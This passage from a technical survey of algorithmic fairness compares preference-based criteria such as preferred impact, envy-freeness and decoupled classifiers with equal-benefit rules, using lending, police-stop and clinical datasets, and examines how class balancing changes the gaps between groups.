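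| Common rate under equal benefit | Wrong under equal benefit, A and B | Wrong under preferred impact, A and B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 90% → 100% |
| 40% | 10%, 10% | 0%, 10% | 90% → 95% |
| 50% | 0%, 20% | 0%, 20% | 90% → 90% |

At a common approval rate of 30%, the bank can return to perfect prediction, because approving 50% of A and 30% of B leaves neither group worse off than under equal benefit. At 40%, the bank can stop refusing the 100 people in A who would repay, but it must still lend to 100 people in B who would default. At 50%, preferred impact removes no errors, because the only errors are loans to people in B who would default. In general, preferred impact removes errors from approving too few people but keeps those from approving too many.

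All three equal-benefit classifiers are 90% accurate, so the bank cannot use accuracy to choose one as the benchmark. The choice determines how many loans preferred impact guarantees B. A benchmark of 30% guarantees B only as many loans as it would get from an accurate bank with no fairness rule, while a benchmark of 50% guarantees B as many as A would get from that bank.

If the groups differ in size, the most accurate equal-benefit classifier applies the larger group's base rate to both groups. When A is larger, that rate is 50%, and switching to preferred impact doesn't improve accuracy. When B is larger, the rate is 30%, and preferred impact permits perfect accuracy. Under perfect knowledge, preferred impact therefore improves on the most accurate equal-benefit classifier only when the group with the lower base rate is at least as large as the other.

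For preferred impact to differ from equal benefit, the bank must also be able to make more loans. If the total number of loans must stay the same as under equal benefit, neither group can rise above the common rate without pushing the other below it, so preferred impact becomes the same as equal benefit. The bargaining analogy then no longer applies, because there is no extra gain to share.

### Why separate cut-offs fail preferred treatment

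Preferred treatment conflicts with using separate cut-offs to equalise benefit. When the bank approved 38% of each group in an earlier example, its cut-offs were 60% for A and 40% for B. But 450 of the 1,000 people in A have a probability above 50%, so at least 45% of A would get a loan at B's cut-off, compared with 38% at their own. Group A would therefore prefer B's cut-off, which violates preferred treatment.

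The same is true of any two cut-offs on a shared score. Everyone above the stricter cut-off is also above the looser one, so the group facing the stricter cut-off never loses by switching, and it gains if any of its members fall between the two. In nearly every realistic case, preferred treatment therefore rules out the most accurate method of reaching equal benefit. Zafar and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because critics could not bring a charge of reverse discrimination against a classifier that meets the condition.

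Separate classifiers can pass if they rank people differently. Suppose *f* relies on employment history, which predicts repayment well in A, and *g* relies on savings, which predict it well in B. Members of A with long employment but small savings would lose by switching to *g*, and they may outnumber those who would gain. The bank could also pass with scores that use group membership. A member of A who applied as a member of B would then get a different score as well as a looser cut-off, and a lower score could cancel the advantage.

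A bank can avoid envy between groups by using one equal-benefit classifier that ignores group membership, but this usually creates envy within a group. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) considers two people in the same group, of whom the most accurate classifier would approve the first and refuse the second. If the bank reverses both decisions to equalise benefit, the first person has reason to envy the second. The best equal-benefit classifier that ignores membership generally makes such reversals. The paper proves that the best one that can use membership never does, because it keeps the order of scores within each group.

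This is because such a classifier applies a lower cut-off to applicants whose files resemble those of B, as Menon and Williamson showed. The bank may then approve a weaker member of A and refuse a stronger one whose file is typical of A. A bank that wants equal benefit with the least loss of accuracy must therefore usually accept envy either between the groups or within them.

### Group preferences and individual preferences

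Preferred treatment concerns each group as a whole. Suppose 40% of A gets a loan under *f* and 30% would get one under *g*. The group prefers *f*, but some people refused under *f* might get a loan under *g*, and they would prefer *g*. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge this and leave individual preferences to later work.

*Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) distinguishes envy-freeness, which it treats as a test before the decision, from "prejudice freeness", which means that nobody regrets their group membership after the decision. A member of A with a 55% chance of repaying would regret being in A if they were refused only because A's cut-off is 60%.

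*Envy-Free Classification* (2018) applies envy-freeness to each individual's outcome, which works best when people want different things. But everyone who applies for a loan wants one, so any applicant with a smaller chance than another would envy them. To prevent envy, the bank would have to give every applicant the same chance, which is the uninformative lottery that also results from requiring equal benefit and equal error rates together. Preferred treatment avoids this because people compare classifiers while keeping their own records. An applicant with a poor record cannot complain that someone with a good record got the loan, as long as the other group's classifier would not give applicants with the same poor record a better chance.

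*Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) proposes a compromise between two rules for treating individuals, individual fairness and envy-freeness. Individual fairness requires that similarly qualified people have similar chances of each outcome, which can be wasteful when preferences differ. If three equally good students each want an interview with a different employer, the university cannot give each of them their favourite. Envy-freeness allows that, but it also entitles a much weaker student to the same interview as a strong one. The compromise lets the university depart from equal chances if each person likes their own outcome at least as much as some alternative that would have satisfied individual fairness.

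This compromise changes nothing for loans. If everyone wants the loan, the difference between two similar applicants' chances of getting it is still limited by the difference in their qualifications, as individual fairness requires. The compromise has advantages in settings such as job recommendations and advertising, where people want different things.

Groups may also disagree with the bank about what counts as a benefit, since a loan that ends in default can harm the borrower. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) notes that work on preference-based fairness often measures a group's preference by how accurate a classifier is for that group.

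### The objection that equality makes someone worse off

When the bank lowers A's selection rate to match B's by refusing people who would repay, no additional person in B gets a loan. Philosophers call this levelling down and have long used it as an objection to the view that equality is good in itself. If equality alone matters, leaving everyone equally badly off is better than leaving some people better off than others.

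Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that standard fairness methods routinely level down. Equal benefit requires the same approval rate for both groups but doesn't specify what it should be, so a bank could satisfy it by approving everyone, no one or the same share of each group. In practice, developers choose the most accurate option, which changes borderline decisions in both groups, raising the lower rate and reducing the higher one until they meet.

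They demonstrated this on the Adult dataset with the Fairlearn library. Under equal benefit, the tool raised the share of women predicted to have high incomes and lowered the share of men. A method from an IBM toolkit did the same on the German credit data. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that developers usually report only the gap between the groups, so readers cannot tell whether it shrank because one group gained or because the other lost.

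The main example is an imagined screening system that misses more future lung cancers among Black patients than among white patients. A positive result leads to follow-up care, which benefits patients who would develop cancer. Doctors can first lower the cut-off for Black patients, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when any more false alarms would be unacceptable, doctors could close it by missing more cancers among white patients, but this would not help any Black patients.

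Requiring equal benefit can even leave both groups with fewer favourable decisions. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) proved that this can happen when the limit on disparity between groups is tightened in a common type of linear classifier, and they demonstrated it on the Adult dataset. The limit restricts only the difference between the groups, so the number of favourable decisions can fall in both. However, their constraint approximates equal benefit using people's distances from the decision boundary, so the result does not show how often exact equal benefit would have this effect.

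Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints instead. The developer maximises accuracy while requiring every group's selection rate, or its true positive rate, to reach a set minimum. Lowering a group's rate never helps meet this requirement. On the Adult dataset, as they raised the minimum selection rate, the women's rate rose until it reached the men's, and then both rose together.

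If the minimum is the common rate of an equal-benefit classifier, this requirement is the same as preferred impact. Mittelstadt and colleagues also tested that case, which they call partial levelling up. They raised the women's rate to what it would have been under equal benefit and left the men's decisions unchanged, which was more accurate than equal benefit. Raising the women's rate to match the men's reduced accuracy more, because the classifier had to approve women who were, by its estimates, more likely to be low earners.

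The objection is weaker when resources are limited. If the bank can make only a fixed number of loans, refusing someone in A frees a loan for someone in B, so A's loss helps somebody. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes this unavoidable levelling down from the kind that a fairness method adds by changing the total number of people selected. Preferred impact prevents only the second kind.

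### When equality is itself the goal

Zafar and colleagues accept that preference-based conditions do not suit every case and that equal shares may sometimes be the real aim. One such case is when the groups compete. Suppose members of A and B are bidding for the same houses, and the bank moves from approving 30% of each group to approving 50% of A and 30% of B. Preferred impact permits this because B gets as many loans as before. But B's members may well be worse off, because they now face more bidders with mortgages. Group benefit does not reflect this effect because it counts only a group's own loans.

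Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept that levelling down can be justified when it removes an unfair advantage or helps to bring about change. In American college sport, for example, prestigious men's teams have received far more money than women's teams. Most colleges could not afford to fund every team at that level, so some levelling down may be reasonable. Another example is Benton County, Oregon, where officials responded to a lawsuit against same-sex marriage by temporarily refusing marriage licences to all couples. They wanted to speed up the extension of marriage to same-sex couples, and gay and lesbian residents understood it that way. By contrast, when a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all. Black residents gained no access, and the closure expressed contempt for them.

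These examples suggest that whether leveling down is justified depends on the decision-maker's reasons and on the consequences, which selection rates do not show. Mittelstadt and colleagues think that developers of classifiers can rarely justify leveling down, because they seldom examine their reasons for it or its consequences.

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) defends equality measures differently, as checks for structural injustice between groups rather than complete theories of a just distribution. On this view, someone can treat unequal approval rates as a reason to investigate without believing that refusing more people in A would improve matters. Mittelstadt and colleagues agree that the measures are useful for diagnosis, but object to using them to choose which classifier to deploy.

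A fairness rule can also demand equality and forbid levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a separate minimum for each group, so a classifier cannot reach equality by lowering the better-off group. In the lending example with perfect knowledge, A's minimum would be a 50% approval rate, because 50% of A repay, and the bank would have to approve at least 50% of B as well. For every 1,000 applicants in B, it would lend to at least 200 people who default.

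## What if groups want accurate decisions rather than favourable ones?

The preference conditions of Zafar and colleagues assume that a group wants as many favourable decisions as possible. In medicine, neither decision is favourable for everyone. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, studied UTICalc, a tool that estimates the risk that a young child with a fever has a urinary tract infection. A positive result is a recommendation to take urine through a catheter. This is uncomfortable and benefits only children who have an infection, so a group with twice as many positive results is not twice as well off.

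Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, call a prediction "polar" if the person being scored always prefers one end of the scale. Everyone wants a high credit rating and a low reoffending score, for example. By contrast, when a patient and a doctor choose a treatment together, both usually want an accurate estimate. Some medical predictions are polar, though, since patients want to rank high when a hospital rations organs or intensive care, and low when doctors consider involuntary commitment. Paulus and Kent think that fairness between groups is an issue mainly for polar predictions, because people's interests conflict there, although biased data can harm a group in either case.

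### What a false positive is worth to a group

The two kinds of preference differ only in how they count false positives. The true negatives, which count towards accuracy, are all the people whose label is negative, minus the false positives. For a group of size N, therefore,

benefit = TP/N + FP/N

accuracy = TP/N − FP/N + (1 − base rate)

In group B of the lending example, benefit is 24% + 7% = 31%, and accuracy is 24% − 7% + 70% = 87%. The 70% is the same for every classifier, so it doesn't affect how the group ranks them. Each false positive is a gain for a group that wants benefit and an equal loss for one that wants accuracy.

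When the base rate is lower, more people could become false positives, and the two verdicts can differ more. The table shows four ways of deciding on B's loans. The second is the lower cut-off that the bank used earlier to approve 38% of each group.

| Rule for B | Benefit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 100% | 30% |
| Cut-off for equal benefit | 38% | 85.6% |
| Original classifier | 31% | 87% |
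| Refuse everyone | 0% | 70% |

Approving everyone is the best rule in the table for B if its members want loans, but the worst if they want accurate decisions. Members who want accuracy would even prefer that the bank refuse all of them. That is a strange preference to assume in loan applicants, unless a default harms a borrower about as much as a repaid loan helps.

Accuracy can be the wrong measure in medicine as well. The original UTICalc recommended a catheter whenever the estimated risk was at least 2%. It caught about 95% of infections but also flagged about 65% of the children without one. Roughly 7% of feverish children under two who come to emergency departments have an infection, so the tool is correct for only about 39% of them. A tool that never recommended a catheter would be correct for about 93%, but it would miss every infection. A missed infection is much worse than a needless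 catheter, but both count equally as errors when measuring accuracy.

Anderson and colleagues instead assigned a value to each outcome, based on the cost of care. They compared the original tool with a version that replaced race with the child's history of infections and the duration of the fever. The new version made true positive rates more equal between Black and other children. Among 112 Black children, it added a catheter recommendation for 27 and removed the recommendation for 7. Yet the average value of the outcomes fell only from 0.9504 to 0.9499, out of a maximum of 1.

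### Two guarantees about accuracy

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, developed a preference-based approach for settings where groups do want accuracy. It uses decoupled classifiers, meaning a separate classifier for each group, trained on that group's data. They compare these with a pooled classifier, which learns from everyone's data and ignores group membership. Decoupled classifiers must meet two conditions:

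- **Rationality:** each group's classifier is at least as accurate for that group as the pooled classifier.
- **Envy-freeness:** each group's classifier is at least as accurate for that group as any other group's classifier.

Both conditions apply to future patients as well as the people in the training data. Ustun and colleagues base them on two principles of medical ethics, doing the best for patients and doing no harm. If the conditions hold, no group's members would get better predictions on average by hiding or misreporting their membership.

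Ustun and colleagues say that if groups want accurate decisions, a majority of each group would prefer its own classifier. Strictly, this can only mean a majority of the people for whom the two classifiers disagree, because everyone else gets the same prediction from both.

The first example has two groups of patients and two yes-or-no features. If a positive means having a disease, every patient wants the correct label.

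| Features | A: positive, negative | Best label for A | B: positive, negative | Best label for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50, 101 | Negative | 100, 50 | Positive |
| Second only | 101, 50 | Positive | 50, 100 | Negative |
| First only | 101, 50 | Positive | 50, 100 | Negative |
| Both | 101, 50 | Positive | 50, 100 | Negative |

The best classifier for A misclassifies 50 people in each of the four rows, or 200 of 604 (33%). The best classifier for B misclassifies 200 of 600, also 33%. A pooled classifier has to give both groups the same label in each row, although the groups need opposite labels. Because A has one more person than B in each row, using A's labels always produces fewer mistakes overall. The most accurate pooled classifier therefore misclassifies 33% of A and 67% of B.

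A developer could require the pooled classifier to be equally accurate for both groups. It would then have to use A's label in two rows and B's in the other two, so it would misclassify 50% of each group. Both groups would get less accurate decisions than they would from their own classifiers.

The conclusion changes if a positive classification means getting a loan. The base rates are 58% in A and 42% in B, and the decoupled classifiers approve 75% of A and 25% of B. A's classifier would also approve 75% of B's members, although it would be wrong about two-thirds of them. B therefore prefers its own classifier if it wants accurate decisions, but it prefers A's if it wants loans, so a pair that is envy-free in terms of accuracy fails preferred treatment in terms of benefit.

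Ustun and colleagues avoid the conflict caused by unequal base rates by assuming that groups want accurate decisions rather than favourable ones. With perfect prediction in the running example, the 20-point benefit gap remains, but it does not count as a grievance because neither group could get more accurate decisions.

### Why group membership as an input is not enough

Telling a single classifier which group each person belongs to may not achieve the same result as decoupling. *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2018), which introduced decoupling, shows why. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off. Adding group membership shifts the total for one group, but the other features keep the same weights for both groups. If a high value of some feature indicates disease in A and health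 in B, the classifier needs opposite weights on that feature for the two groups. In the paper's example, no single linear classifier does better than a coin toss on both groups, while decoupled ones are always right.

Dwork and colleagues call the accuracy lost by using one classifier for all groups the cost of coupling. They proved that in the worst case this loss is at least 25 percentage points for linear classifiers, and also for decision trees of limited size. They caution that applying different rules to different groups is illegal in some places for tasks such as hiring, and that someone could use separate classifiers to discriminate.

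### Why splitting can harm small groups

With unlimited data, training on each group separately would find the best classifier for every group, and both guarantees would hold. But a classifier trained on little data can fit chance patterns in the training sample and predict poorly for new people. A small group may therefore be better off with a pooled classifier, which learns from many more records, even if some are less relevant to that group.

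Ustun and colleagues derived a group size that is large enough to rule this out. Let *H* be the number of classifiers that the training method can choose from, *k* the number of groups, and *δ* the acceptable probability that a guarantee fails. Let *ε* be the smallest advantage in training accuracy that the group's own classifier has over any alternative. The guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − *δ* if every group has a positive *ε* and contains at least

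(64 ln *H* + 4 ln(2*k*²/*δ*)) / *ε*²

people. With 1,000 possible classifiers, four groups, a 5% probability of failure and an advantage of 5 points, each group needs about 187,000 people. An advantage of 10 points reduces this to about 47,000. Smaller groups may still be fine, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is so demanding, however, that in practice a developer has to test the guarantees on new data.

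The problem grows when several attributes define the groups. Three yes-or-no attributes give eight groups and ten give 1,024, many of them tiny or empty. Ustun and colleagues therefore let a procedure choose which attributes to split on:

1. The procedure starts with the pooled classifier for everyone.
2. It tries every split that leaves enough data, such as men and women, and trains a classifier for each part. It keeps the split with the lowest estimated risk that some group would prefer another classifier.
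3. It repeats this within the resulting parts until no acceptable split is left. The result is a tree, which might separate young men from old men but use one classifier for all women.
4. It tests the tree from each stage on records that it has not used for training, and discards any tree under which some group would clearly do better with another classifier.
5. From the remaining trees, it picks the best one by a chosen measure, such as the lowest error for the worst-served group.

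The tests always compare the smallest groups the attributes define. Even if all women share a classifier, the procedure checks young women and old women separately, so it can detect poor results for one of these groups when the classifier performs well for women on average.

The test in the fourth step accepts a tree unless there is significant evidence against it. Small groups rarely provide such evidence, so the protection is weakest for the groups that splitting is most likely to harm. Ustun and colleagues mention the opposite test, which would allow a split only with significant evidence in its favour.

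### What the experiments found

Ustun and colleagues tested the procedure on Adult, two versions of the COMPAS data, and medical data on sleep apnoea and lung cancer. They compared it with Zafar and colleagues' training method and with a separate logistic regression for each group. The table shows the number of statistically significant violations of either guarantee on test data. The last two columns give results for the tree procedure in percentage points. The accuracy gap is the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups, and its change is measured against the pooled classifier.

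| Dataset | Groups | Violations: Zafar and colleagues | Violations: separate regressions | Violations: tree | Largest gain for a group | Change in accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 10.0 | +1.9 |
| Sleep apnoea | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30.8 | −6.8 |
| COMPAS, any arrest | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2.2 | −2.6 |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.8 | +0.8 |
| COMPAS, violent crime | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14.4 | −8.4 |

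Overall error was similar across the methods, so they differed mainly in their effects on small groups. The accuracy gap grew on two datasets, which the guarantees allow because they do not require equal accuracy.

Much of the tree's success probably came from training each classifier with integer programming, a search method that minimises the actual number of mistakes. When Ustun and colleagues used logistic regression instead, the same tree procedure produced five violations across the datasets, as many as separate regressions without a tree.

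On the Adult dataset, Zafar and colleagues' method produced violations even on its training data. Ustun and colleagues attribute such failures to small groups and to the method's use of a smooth substitute for the count of decisions, which outliers can distort. These violations concerned accuracy, so the test doesn't show how often the method breaks the original, benefit-based condition. That condition can also fail because the ramp function is only approximate.

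Before the experiments, Ustun and colleagues evened out the numbers of positives and negatives within groups. This removed most or all of the difference in base rates, so the results provide little evidence about how well the method works when base rates differ.

### When group membership makes predictions worse

Adding attributes such as sex, age or race to a clinical model can increase its error for some groups, although models usually include them on the assumption that more information can only help. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, checked this assumption with the same two guarantees. In a model that screens for sleep apnoea, adding age and sex reduced the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

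Giving a model group attributes can reduce its total mistakes while making it less accurate for one group. In an invented example with sharply different base rates, a disease affects all 25 young men and all 25 old women, but none of the 24 young women or 27 old men. A model without age and sex calls everyone healthy and makes 50 mistakes. A linear model with age and sex can add one amount to the score for being young and another for being female, but it cannot treat young women as a special case. The best such model makes only 24 mistakes, but it misclassifies all 24 young women, whom the simpler model had classified correctly.

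Suriyakumar and colleagues then tested six clinical datasets. On four of them, logistic regression with group attributes as ordinary inputs gave at least one group a significantly higher error than necessary. They had first corrected imbalances between positives and negatives across the groups, because these would have produced "trivial" violations, so models trained on unadjusted data might do worse. Using separate classifiers for each group did not always fix the problem, and on one dataset it increased the error for HIV-positive patients over 30 by 10%.

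In a case study of 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury, adding sex and race to a model that predicts death lowered the overall error by 1.4 percentage points, to 27.1%. But it raised the error by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men in the "other" racial category, whose error would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported a different race. The simplest remedy is to use the model without group attributes for any group that it predicts more accurately. Black women gained most from a classifier of their own, which cut their error by more than 30 points from 55.5%.

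Whether a group gains can also depend on how the gain is measured. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* compared models by net benefit, which credits true positives and deducts a weighted count of false positives. By this measure, including race helped Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, but a model without race was better for white and Black patients.

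Developers may be unable to tell whether every group gains. In *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* (2022), Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the data, no test can reliably verify this for a classifier with 19 or more yes-or-no group attributes, even with data on all eight billion people alive. Nineteen attributes define 524,288 groups, which leaves about 15,000 people in each. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that each group contain more people than there are groups.

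Real datasets reach such limits much sooner. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, predicted whether 13,337 intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. Adding age and race improved accuracy by 0.26 points overall but appeared to reduce it by 2.2 points for the 696 younger non-white patients. They calculated that because 0.2 points is such a small difference, any test of whether every group gained at least that much could be wrong at least 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They concluded that a developer would probably keep the model without age and race.

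### Learning the groups from the data

All these methods require data on each person's group, which the law or privacy rules may make unavailable. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* proposes learning a division of the population from people's other features instead. A neural network assigns people to groups, and each group gets its own logistic regression. The method trains the network and the regressions together, rewarding divisions in which each group's classifier performs better for that group than the pooled classifier and the other groups' classifiers. A penalty stops the network from putting nearly everyone in the same group.

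The table compares accuracy with two learned groups, two groups based on a recorded attribute (race, sex or age, depending on the dataset), and no groups.

| Dataset | Learned groups | Recorded groups | Pooled classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.4% | 80.7% | 81.3% |
| COMPAS, violent crime | 81.9% | 79.9% | 81.4% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 65.9% | 70.7% |
| Bank marketing | 90.2% | 88.8% | 88.9% |

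Splitting by a recorded attribute lowered accuracy on all four datasets, while splitting by the learned groups raised it. The method also had no violations of rationality or envy-freeness on Adult or either version of COMPAS. The comparison with Ustun and colleagues' work includes only their logistic regression versions and omits the tree that minimised mistakes directly, which also had no violations on those datasets.

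Here the guarantees apply only to the learned groups. On COMPAS, one of these contained a larger share of non-white men under 45 than the other, but neither matched any social group. Women or Black defendants could therefore get worse predictions than a pooled classifier would give them, even if both learned groups get better ones. The training objective also rewards reducing a group's envy, whether by improving that group's own classifier or by making the other classifiers worse for it, which helps no one.

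In the study's test on Adult, 91% of people also had no reason for envy, meaning that no other available classifier would have been right where their own was wrong. The method misclassified 17% of people, so for more than half of its mistakes, either the pooled classifier or the other group's classifier would have been right.

*Envy-Free Classification* uses a stricter, individual form of envy-freeness, which compares outcomes rather than classifiers. Bob can have a worse credit card than Alice without envying her, if its rewards suit him better. Similarly, a sick patient wants a positive diagnosis and a healthy patient wants a negative one. But if two patients have identical records and only one is sick, a classifier must give both the same chance of a positive. The sick patient will envy anyone with a higher chance and the healthy patient will envy anyone with a lower one, so, as with loans,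 only equal chances for everybody prevent envy. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) proves a weaker result, that treating people consistently prevents envy among those who are alike in all relevant attributes. The two patients with identical records therefore do not envy each other, even though one of them gets the wrong diagnosis.

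## What does balancing the classes across the whole dataset do to the gap between groups?

In many datasets one class is rare, and a model can achieve high accuracy by never predicting it. About 97% of the pedestrians in the New York police records that Zafar and colleagues used had no weapon, so a classifier trained on those records was 97% accurate when it labelled everyone unarmed. Developers often respond by balancing the classes, so that positives and negatives count equally in training. Balancing doesn't use group membership, but it can still change the gap between groups considerably.

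The rare class is often the one that matters, as in the examples of fraud, rare diseases and malicious software in *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* (Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla, 2022). A classifier that ignores the rare class can also pass fairness tests. If it misses nearly every positive in both groups, the groups have almost the same error rates, as Iosifidis, Roy and Ntoutsi (2022) point out in *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting*. They recommend judging classifiers by balanced error, which is 50% for the classifier that labels every pedestrian unarmed.

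There are four common ways to balance classes:

- Undersampling discards random members of the common class.
- Random oversampling copies random members of the rare class.
- SMOTE, short for synthetic minority oversampling technique, invents new members of the rare class. It takes a real one and a similar one, and creates a record somewhere between them.
- Class weights keep the data as they are but make each mistake about the rare class count for more.

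### One shift for everybody

In the lending example, 800 of the 2,000 applicants would repay and 1,200 would default. To balance the classes by undersampling, the bank keeps all the repayers and a random two-thirds of the defaulters. Consider 100 applicants with identical files, of whom 40 would repay. The balanced sample contains the 40 repayers and, on average, 40 of the 60 defaulters. A model trained on this sample will estimate such applicants' chance of repaying at 50%, when it is actually 40%.

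The same thing happens at every score. Let *p* be an applicant's true probability of repaying, *q* the probability in the balanced sample, and *k* the share of defaulters that the bank keeps. Then

*q*/(1 − *q*) = (1/*k*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

so balancing multiplies everyone's odds of repaying by 1/*k*, which is 1.5 here. Taking logarithms turns the factor into a constant that the model adds to everyone's log-odds, whichever group they belong to. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, note that in a logistic regression only the intercept has to change to correct for this. Class weights should have the same effect, because a repayer with a weight of 1.5 counts as one and a half repayers.

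Adding a constant doesn't change the order of the applicants, so it affects decisions in the same way as moving the cut-off. A score of 50% in the balanced sample corresponds to a true probability equal to the overall base rate. If the bank keeps its 50% cut-off after balancing, it is in effect using a cut-off of 40% for both groups. On the Adult dataset, where 25% of people are high earners, the effective cut-off falls from 50% to 25%.

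The change in the approval gap depends on how many people in each group have probabilities between the two cut-offs, 40% and 50%. The original classifier approved 45% of A and 31% of B, a gap of 14 points. Suppose 70 members of B are in that range, so B's approval rate rises to 38%. If 70 members of A are also in the range, A's rate rises to 52% and the gap stays at 14 points. If A has 120 members in the range, the gap grows to 19 points, and if it has 20, the gap shrinks to 9.

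Balancing the classes may widen the gap between groups when positives are rare. A classifier that selects hardly anyone cannot select one group much more often than another. Balancing makes it select more people, so the gap can be larger. This may be why the gap grew in Narla's test on farm loans, where the adjusted model flagged far more businesses.

### What balancing did to the police-stop data

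Zafar and colleagues balanced the police records by undersampling before training and testing their classifiers. They kept all 2,916 stops in which the police found a weapon and a random 2,916 of the 81,953 in which the police found none. As before, a positive means no weapon and is good for the pedestrian. The counts below come from the paper's appendix, and the odds and gaps are calculated from them.

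| | Black pedestrians | White pedestrians | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weapon, all stops | 77,337 of 79,450 (97%) | 4,616 of 5,419 (85%) | Gap of 12 points |
| Odds of having no weapon, all stops | 36.6 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 | Ratio of 6.4 |
| No weapon, balanced data | 2,756 of 4,869 (57%) | 160 of 963 (17%) | Gap of 40 points |
| Odds of having no weapon, balanced data | 1.3 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | Ratio of 6.5 |

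Balancing kept one unarmed pedestrian in 28, which divided both groups' odds of being unarmed by about 28. The ratio between the odds therefore changed only slightly, due to chance in the sampling. But the base-rate gap more than tripled, because balancing moved both groups from near 100% towards the middle of the scale, where the same ratio of odds makes a much larger difference in percentage points.

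Balancing the classes can make equal benefit appear to require a larger loss of accuracy. On the full set of stops, a classifier that flags no one gives both groups the same benefit and is 96.6% accurate, so requiring equal benefit can lower accuracy by at most 3.4 points. On the balanced data, the same classifier is 50% accurate, so the loss can be much larger.

Balancing also raises the minimum loss of accuracy that equal benefit requires. If the police knew exactly who was armed, the most accurate equal-benefit classifier would apply the larger group's base rate to both groups, as in the lending example, so all its mistakes would concern white pedestrians. It would misclassify 12% of them in the original data, or 0.8% of all stops, and 40% of them in the balanced data, or 6.6% of all stops. The overall figure grows faster because balancing also raised the white share of the records from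 6% to 17%. Balancing therefore probably accounts for much of the accuracy loss that Zafar and colleagues measured under equal benefit, and much of the large gain from preferred impact on this dataset.

They balanced the classes because losses of accuracy are easier to interpret on balanced data. They also tried class weights on the original records and got similar predictions, as the constant shift would suggest.

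Balancing also implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. With a 50% cut-off on the balanced data, the police would in effect stop anyone whose chance of carrying a weapon was above 3.4%. That is the best policy if leaving one armed person alone is as bad as stopping 28 unarmed people. Someone could defend that view, but a developer who balances the data to get a more useful classifier may not realise they have adopted it.

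In these data, the classifier without constraints unexpectedly left Black pedestrians alone more often than white ones, because the police had found weapons on a larger share of the white people they stopped. These base rates describe only the people the police chose to stop.

### Balancing methods on other datasets

In *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021) trained a logistic regression on the Adult dataset with and without four balancing methods. A positive is a prediction of high income, which they treat as favourable. The gaps are in percentage points.

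| Training data | High earners identified | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | 83% | 21 | 24 |
| Undersampling | 74% | 76% | 37 | 36 |
| Random oversampling | 74% | 75% | 35 | 34 |
| SMOTE | 70% | 70% | 33 | 37 |
| SMOTE with clustering | 73% | 74% | 36 | 35 |

The larger selection gaps are what one would expect from a lower shared cut-off. Going by the reported error rates, undersampling raised the share of people the model predicted to be high earners from about 16% to 36%. More people in both groups got the favourable prediction, but the advantaged group gained more.

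Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that all four methods damaged fairness, but the average of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates, which they also measured, improved under three of them. That average is also hard to reconcile with their other figures. Under undersampling it was 9 points, while the gap in true positive rates was 36. Both figures can be right only if the disadvantaged group's false positive rate was at least 18 points higher than the other group's, and in that case the selection gap could not be close to 37 points. The direction of the change in selection rates is plausible, but its size is less certain.

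Yan, Kao and Ferrara (2020), in *Fair class balancing*, also found that common balancing techniques made unfairness worse in real data, and proposed an alternative that does not require knowing anyone's group. *Measuring fairness of synthetic oversampling on credit datasets* found, across four datasets, that synthetic oversampling affected the gap between men and women more when the classifier was weak. This may be because a weak classifier gives most people a score near the overall base rate, so many decisions can reverse when balancing moves the cut-off from 50% to the base rate.

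Another explanation is that oversampling mostly copies members of the advantaged group. Wang, Saxena and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams*, used data on a bank's marketing campaign, where 24% of the customers had signed up for the product. Random oversampling added 11,788 copies of customers who had signed up, and only 15% of the copies came from the disadvantaged group. Wang and colleagues regard this as an increase in bias, but every customer who had signed up was equally likely to be copied, so the disadvantaged group's share of sign-ups should stay about the same. The copies raise the base rate in both groups, and whether the gap between the rates grows depends on the original rates.

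Dablain and colleagues report better results with a different procedure, which equalises the number of records across protected groups as well as classes. It improved both accuracy and several measures of equal error rates. *FairBalance* (2021) also aims for equal error rates, using weights that depend on group. Neither method shifts everyone's log-odds by the same constant, so these results do not show that balancing the classes alone is harmless.

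### Using class weights to equalise accuracy

Balancing the classes can make accuracy more equal across groups. If the groups have the same error rates, the accuracy gap is the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the false positive and false negative rates. A classifier trained on data with few positives usually misses many of them and produces few false positives, so that difference is large. Giving both classes equal weight tends to bring the two rates closer.

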